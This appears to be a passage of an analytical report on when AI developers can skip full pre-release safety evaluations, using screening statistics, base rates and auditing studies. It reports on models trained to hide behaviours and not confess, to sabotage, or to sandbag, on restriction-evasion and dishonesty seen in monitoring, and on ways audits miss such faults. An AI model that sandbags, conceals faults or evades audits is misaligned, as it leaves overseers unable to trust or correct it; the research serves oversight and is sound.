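Adding a middle option weakens the case for skipping further evaluation after a pass. Suppose models that pass instead get a shorter evaluation that costs 25 units and catches 85% of the dangerous models it examines.

| What a pass does | Average cost | Models missed | Best choice if a miss costs |
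|---|---|---|---|
| Clears the model | 17.5 | 0.725% | Less than about 3,900 units |
| Shortens the full evaluation | 34.25 | 0.30% | About 3,900 to 33,500 units |
| Only sets the order of later tests | 51 | 0.25% | More than about 33,500 units |

The base rate matters just as much. The next table again compares only two options, clearing models that pass the first screen and fully evaluating every model.

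| Share of models that are dangerous | Average cost with the screen | Extra misses per 10,000 models | Skipping pays if a miss costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 16.0 | 1 | 358,000 units |
| 1% | 16.3 | 9.5 | 35,500 units |
| 5% | 17.5 | 47.5 | 6,800 units |
| 20% | 22.0 | 190 | 1,500 units |
| 50% | 31.0 | 475 | 400 units |

Suppose the full evaluation costs $1.9 million, as the laboratory trial with novices did. One unit is then $38,000, and at a 5% base rate the break-even harm is about $260 million. METR's template suggests that a catastrophic risk might mean thousands of deaths or the equivalent of billions of dollars in damage. If a miss would cause $1 billion of harm, skipping pays only when fewer than about 1.3% of models are dangerous. At $5 billion, the limit is about 0.3%.

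Delay can change whether the full evaluation is worth running. If waiting for it costs another $30 million in lost sales, the break-even harm at a 5% base rate rises to about $4.5 billion. But a company can avoid much of that delay by starting the evaluation earlier, which also removes much of the reason to skip it. The calculation also has to include harm to outsiders, because a company that counts only its own lawsuits and lost customers will skip the evaluation too often.

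Lowering the screen's threshold for flagging also makes skipping safer. With the sensitivity of 0.999 and specificity of 0.30 from the medical example, the average cost rises to about 37 units, but the break-even harm rises to about 279,000. This is the best argument for an oversensitive screen like the one in METR's template, though a developer would have to show that its screen was that sensitive.

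If the two tests' errors are correlated, skipping the full evaluation does less damage. At the extreme, where the screen misses every model that the full evaluation misses, the break-even harm rises to 13,000 units. *Addressing the need for economic modelling*, which gives guidance on medical test studies, recommends that researchers consider reporting such correlations when several tests are strongly related.

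Managers may refuse to put a price on a disaster. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* describes how to infer the relative harm of a miss from the risk at which someone would act. If a man would have a biopsy only when his risk of prostate cancer was at least 20%, he is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. In the 5% example, a model that passes the screen still has a 0.75% chance of being dangerous. A manager who skips the full evaluation at that point is treating a miss as less than about 133 times as bad as an unnecessary evaluation, which few managers would defend if the miss could kill thousands of people.

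### How many trials a rare behaviour needs

The screen's sensitivity depends partly on how many trials it includes. If a model misbehaves with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of seeing it at least once in n trials is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In Anthropic's automated audit of Mythos Preview, another model probed its behaviour in simulated situations over 2,300 sessions. The table gives the chance that an audit of that size would include at least one example of a given behaviour.

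| How often the behaviour occurs | Trials needed for a 95% chance of seeing it | Chance of seeing it in 2,300 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | Nearly 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 90% |
| 1 in 10,000 (0.01%) | 30,000 | 21% |
| 1 in 500,000 (0.0002%) | 1.5 million | 0.5% |

The last two rows are realistic. When Anthropic monitored internal use, it found attempts to get around restrictions in less than 0.01% of the model's completions, and clearly dishonest behaviour in early versions in less than 0.0002%. The comparison is rough because a session can contain many completions, and the audit's scenarios are meant to provoke bad behaviour, which should raise its frequency. However, the sessions came from only about 1,150 scenarios, and repeating a scenario gives less information than running a different one.

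The same formula gives the highest incident rate consistent with a clean result at 95% confidence. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons: if a complication has not occurred in n operations, and n is over 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n. A clean audit of 2,300 independent trials is therefore consistent with an incident rate of up to 0.13%. At that rate, 100,000 similar sessions after release would produce about 130 incidents.

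These figures are valid only if the grader detects the behaviour every time it occurs. If the grader detects only half of the cases, detecting a behaviour with a frequency of 0.01% takes about 60,000 trials.

Training provides additional trials at little extra cost. Anthropic had an older model summarise several hundred thousand transcripts from Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning and rate them for surprising or worrying behaviour. The review found attempts to get around network restrictions in about 0.05% of training episodes. Because training produces these transcripts anyway, reviewing them should be part of any first screen. But Anthropic could not tell how the behaviour would carry over to real use, and a clean training record would be similarly hard to interpret.

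Testers can also learn more from each prompt by estimating how likely it is to produce a harmful answer, even if the model usually refuses. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) did this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They fitted a trend to the ten riskiest prompts in a small test and extended it to predict the riskiest prompt in a much larger set. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

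A factor of ten is too wide for a precise limit, but a developer can still learn from the forecast that a clean test is likely to be followed by failures at scale. The method depends on test prompts that resemble what users will send, and it uses so few that an unusual test set can distort the forecast.

### Finding the screen's own misses

A company can't learn how many dangerous models its screen misses if it fully evaluates only the ones the screen flags. Medical researchers call the resulting error verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an example with 500 patients. A scan flags 100 of them, and 75 of those have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5.

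Among the patients who had biopsies, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. But if one in eight of all 400 patients with normal scans has cancer, the scan missed about 50 cancers. It caught about 67, since two thirds of the 100 flagged patients have cancer. The corrected sensitivity is 67 out of 117, or 57%.

Even the corrected figure is imprecise, because it depends on so few cases. If the 40 biopsies had found one cancer instead of two, the estimate would have been 87% instead of 77%, and if they had found none, it would have been 100%. Cronin and Vickers found that in a typical screening study, where 10% of 5,000 people get the definitive test, the corrected measure of accuracy could be as imprecise as one from a study of 100 people who all get it.

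The remedy is to give the full evaluation to a random share of the cases that pass. If staff instead pick the cases that worry them, the sample will contain too many dangerous ones. They can still investigate the cases that worry them, but should count them separately.

Randomly checking whole models that the screen cleared catches some dangerous ones but gives a poor estimate of how many the screen misses. In the 5% example, fully evaluating a random fifth of the cleared models raises the average cost from 17.5 to 24.2 units and lowers misses from 0.725% to 0.63%. But the company would have to evaluate about 420 cleared models, more than any developer has, for a 95% chance of finding at least one dangerous model. Random checks work much better for transcripts, where a company can have people read a random thousand of those that an automated filter passed.

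A developer can test the screen by planting faults in models. It trains some models to misbehave in a known way, mixes them with ordinary ones, and checks which ones the screen flags. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an automated agent uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a much larger set of 56 models. They gave each model one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring Russia's interests, and trained it further not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses per run. With ordinary chat alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool, which used a second model to write varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%.

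The result depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the fault. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned the faulty behaviour from documents describing it. It succeeded in 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned from examples of the behaviour and had been trained more strongly not to confess. A developer that tests its screen on only one kind of planted fault could badly overestimate how well the screen works. Some tools that produced useful evidence on their own didn't help the agent, which often ignored or misread them. A developer should therefore test the whole screen as staff will run it.

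Lowering the screen's sensitivity in the 5% example from 0.90 to 0.58 would reduce the break-even harm from about 6,800 units to about 1,700. This is only illustrative because identifying a hidden behaviour is harder than flagging a model as suspicious. AuditBench also can't measure false alarms, because every model in it has a planted behaviour.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, without training them to hide it, and mixed them with two harmless ones. A researcher working with an automated auditor classified all five correctly within two hours. The auditor's own report and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two in individual transcripts, but lost that evidence when it averaged and summarised about 2,100 of them. A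 screen should therefore send its most worrying transcripts to a person, even if the average score looks fine.

Catching three out of three sabotaging models is weak evidence of high sensitivity, because a method that catches only 37% of such models would catch three in a row about 5% of the time.

Models that deliberately underperform are harder to find. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), testers could not reliably distinguish them from harmless models, though the exercise was too small to give a detection rate. Training on a single correct answer to the task restored the underperforming models' full ability. It sometimes improved the harmless models too, so it was a poor way to tell the two apart. But a screen for dangerous abilities has to measure what a model can do, whether or not it was deliberately underperforming, so this training is a promising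 step to add before scoring.

Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small, recognisable part of its internal workings, while a fault that emerges during ordinary training may be more diffuse. If a screen does poorly on planted faults, that is therefore a strong reason not to rely on it to clear models, but a good result only modestly supports doing so.

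### Margins, rehearsals and expiry

A screen also needs rules for what happens around it. The settings below are suggestions, and the last column gives the support for each.

| Rule | Suggested setting | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Safety margin | Raise the alarm well below the score that would indicate danger | Calculation, but its size is a judgement |
| Dry run | Run the whole screen on an earlier snapshot and on a model with a planted fault | Anthropic's experience with its 24-hour check |
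| Early start | Begin slow tests on a snapshot and repeat the most doubtful parts on the release candidate | Judgement |
| Expiry | End a pass when the model has further training, gets new tools or loses a safeguard, and after six months in any case | Judgement, similar to METR's schedule |
| Power to stop | Let one named person outside the product team hold the release | Indirect evidence from experiments |

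Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, offer a way to think about the margin. In their model, tests reveal the highest level of danger they can demonstrate, which may be below the true level. If the tests are equally sensitive at every level, the chance that they show a model has reached the alarm is

1 − e^(−k × d)

where d is how far the model's true ability is above the alarm and k is the sensitivity of the tests. Suppose k is 0.5 per point. With the alarm exactly at the danger level, a model one point past that level sets it off only 39% of the time. With the alarm six points lower, a model that has just reached the danger level sets it off 95% of the time. Less sensitive tests need a wider margin.

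Starting the evaluation on an earlier snapshot can save most of the waiting time. If a full evaluation takes 20 days and a good snapshot is ready 30 days before the release candidate, the company can have the results 10 days before the candidate is ready. It might then spend five days repeating, on the candidate, the parts where the snapshot came closest to the alarm threshold. The snapshot's results may not hold for the candidate, so the company should rerun the whole evaluation if the later training was extensive or the repeated scores have moved noticeably.

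METR's template makes one named person responsible for making sure the company runs its evaluations on time, makes a genuine effort to draw out the model's abilities, and keeps its safeguards up to date. Giving that person the power to hold a release goes further than the template. In the experiments on failing products, a new decision-maker was the most effective remedy, which supports choosing someone who did not champion the model. The need for a safety lead on AI teams supports choosing one person over a committee.

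### Are the numbers only guesses?

Nobody knows the base rate of dangerous models, the sensitivity of the screen or how much harm a catastrophe would do, so a break-even figure may do little more than make guesses look scientific. Sensitivity alone is hard to measure. In one of Korevaar and colleagues' examples, researchers would need 179 infected children to show that a throat-infection test's sensitivity exceeds 0.85 when they expect it to be 0.92. To show that a screen misses fewer than 1 dangerous model in 1,000, a developer would have to test it on about 3,000 dangerous models without a miss. The 56 models in AuditBench cover only 14 behaviours.

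However, a company that skips an evaluation is already acting on some view of these numbers, even if it hasn't written them down. The decision also needs much less precision than the figures suggest. In the example, a company that thinks a miss would cost 100,000 units should run the full evaluation whether the base rate is 1%, 5% or 20%. If it thinks the rate could be either 0.1% or 1%, the decision depends on which is right, so it knows to refine its estimate of the base rate. Bova and colleagues similarly accept that the quantities in their model are hard to measure, but argue that even knowing which levels of danger the tests cover better or worse is useful.

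Using the most pessimistic value in every part of the calculation is a poor solution. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using upper 95% limits out of caution can backfire when people rely on them in later decisions. Suppose a company has run 100 trials for one danger and seen nothing, and 10,000 trials for another and seen it five times. The upper limit for the first is 3%, while the observed rate of the second is 0.05%. If the company compared these figures, it would treat the first danger as 60 times as likely, mainly because it had tested for it less. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes the same problem in drug safety, where the 3/n rule can make a side effect not seen in trials appear more common than it is.

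A company should state its best estimate of the base rate, a plausible range and its reasons before it sees the screen's result. Otherwise, managers under pressure can adjust the base rate until skipping the full evaluation looks worthwhile. If the decision depends on which value in the range is right, and the company can't narrow the range in time, it should run the full evaluation. An unnecessary evaluation costs 50 units in the example, while a miss could cost thousands of times as much.
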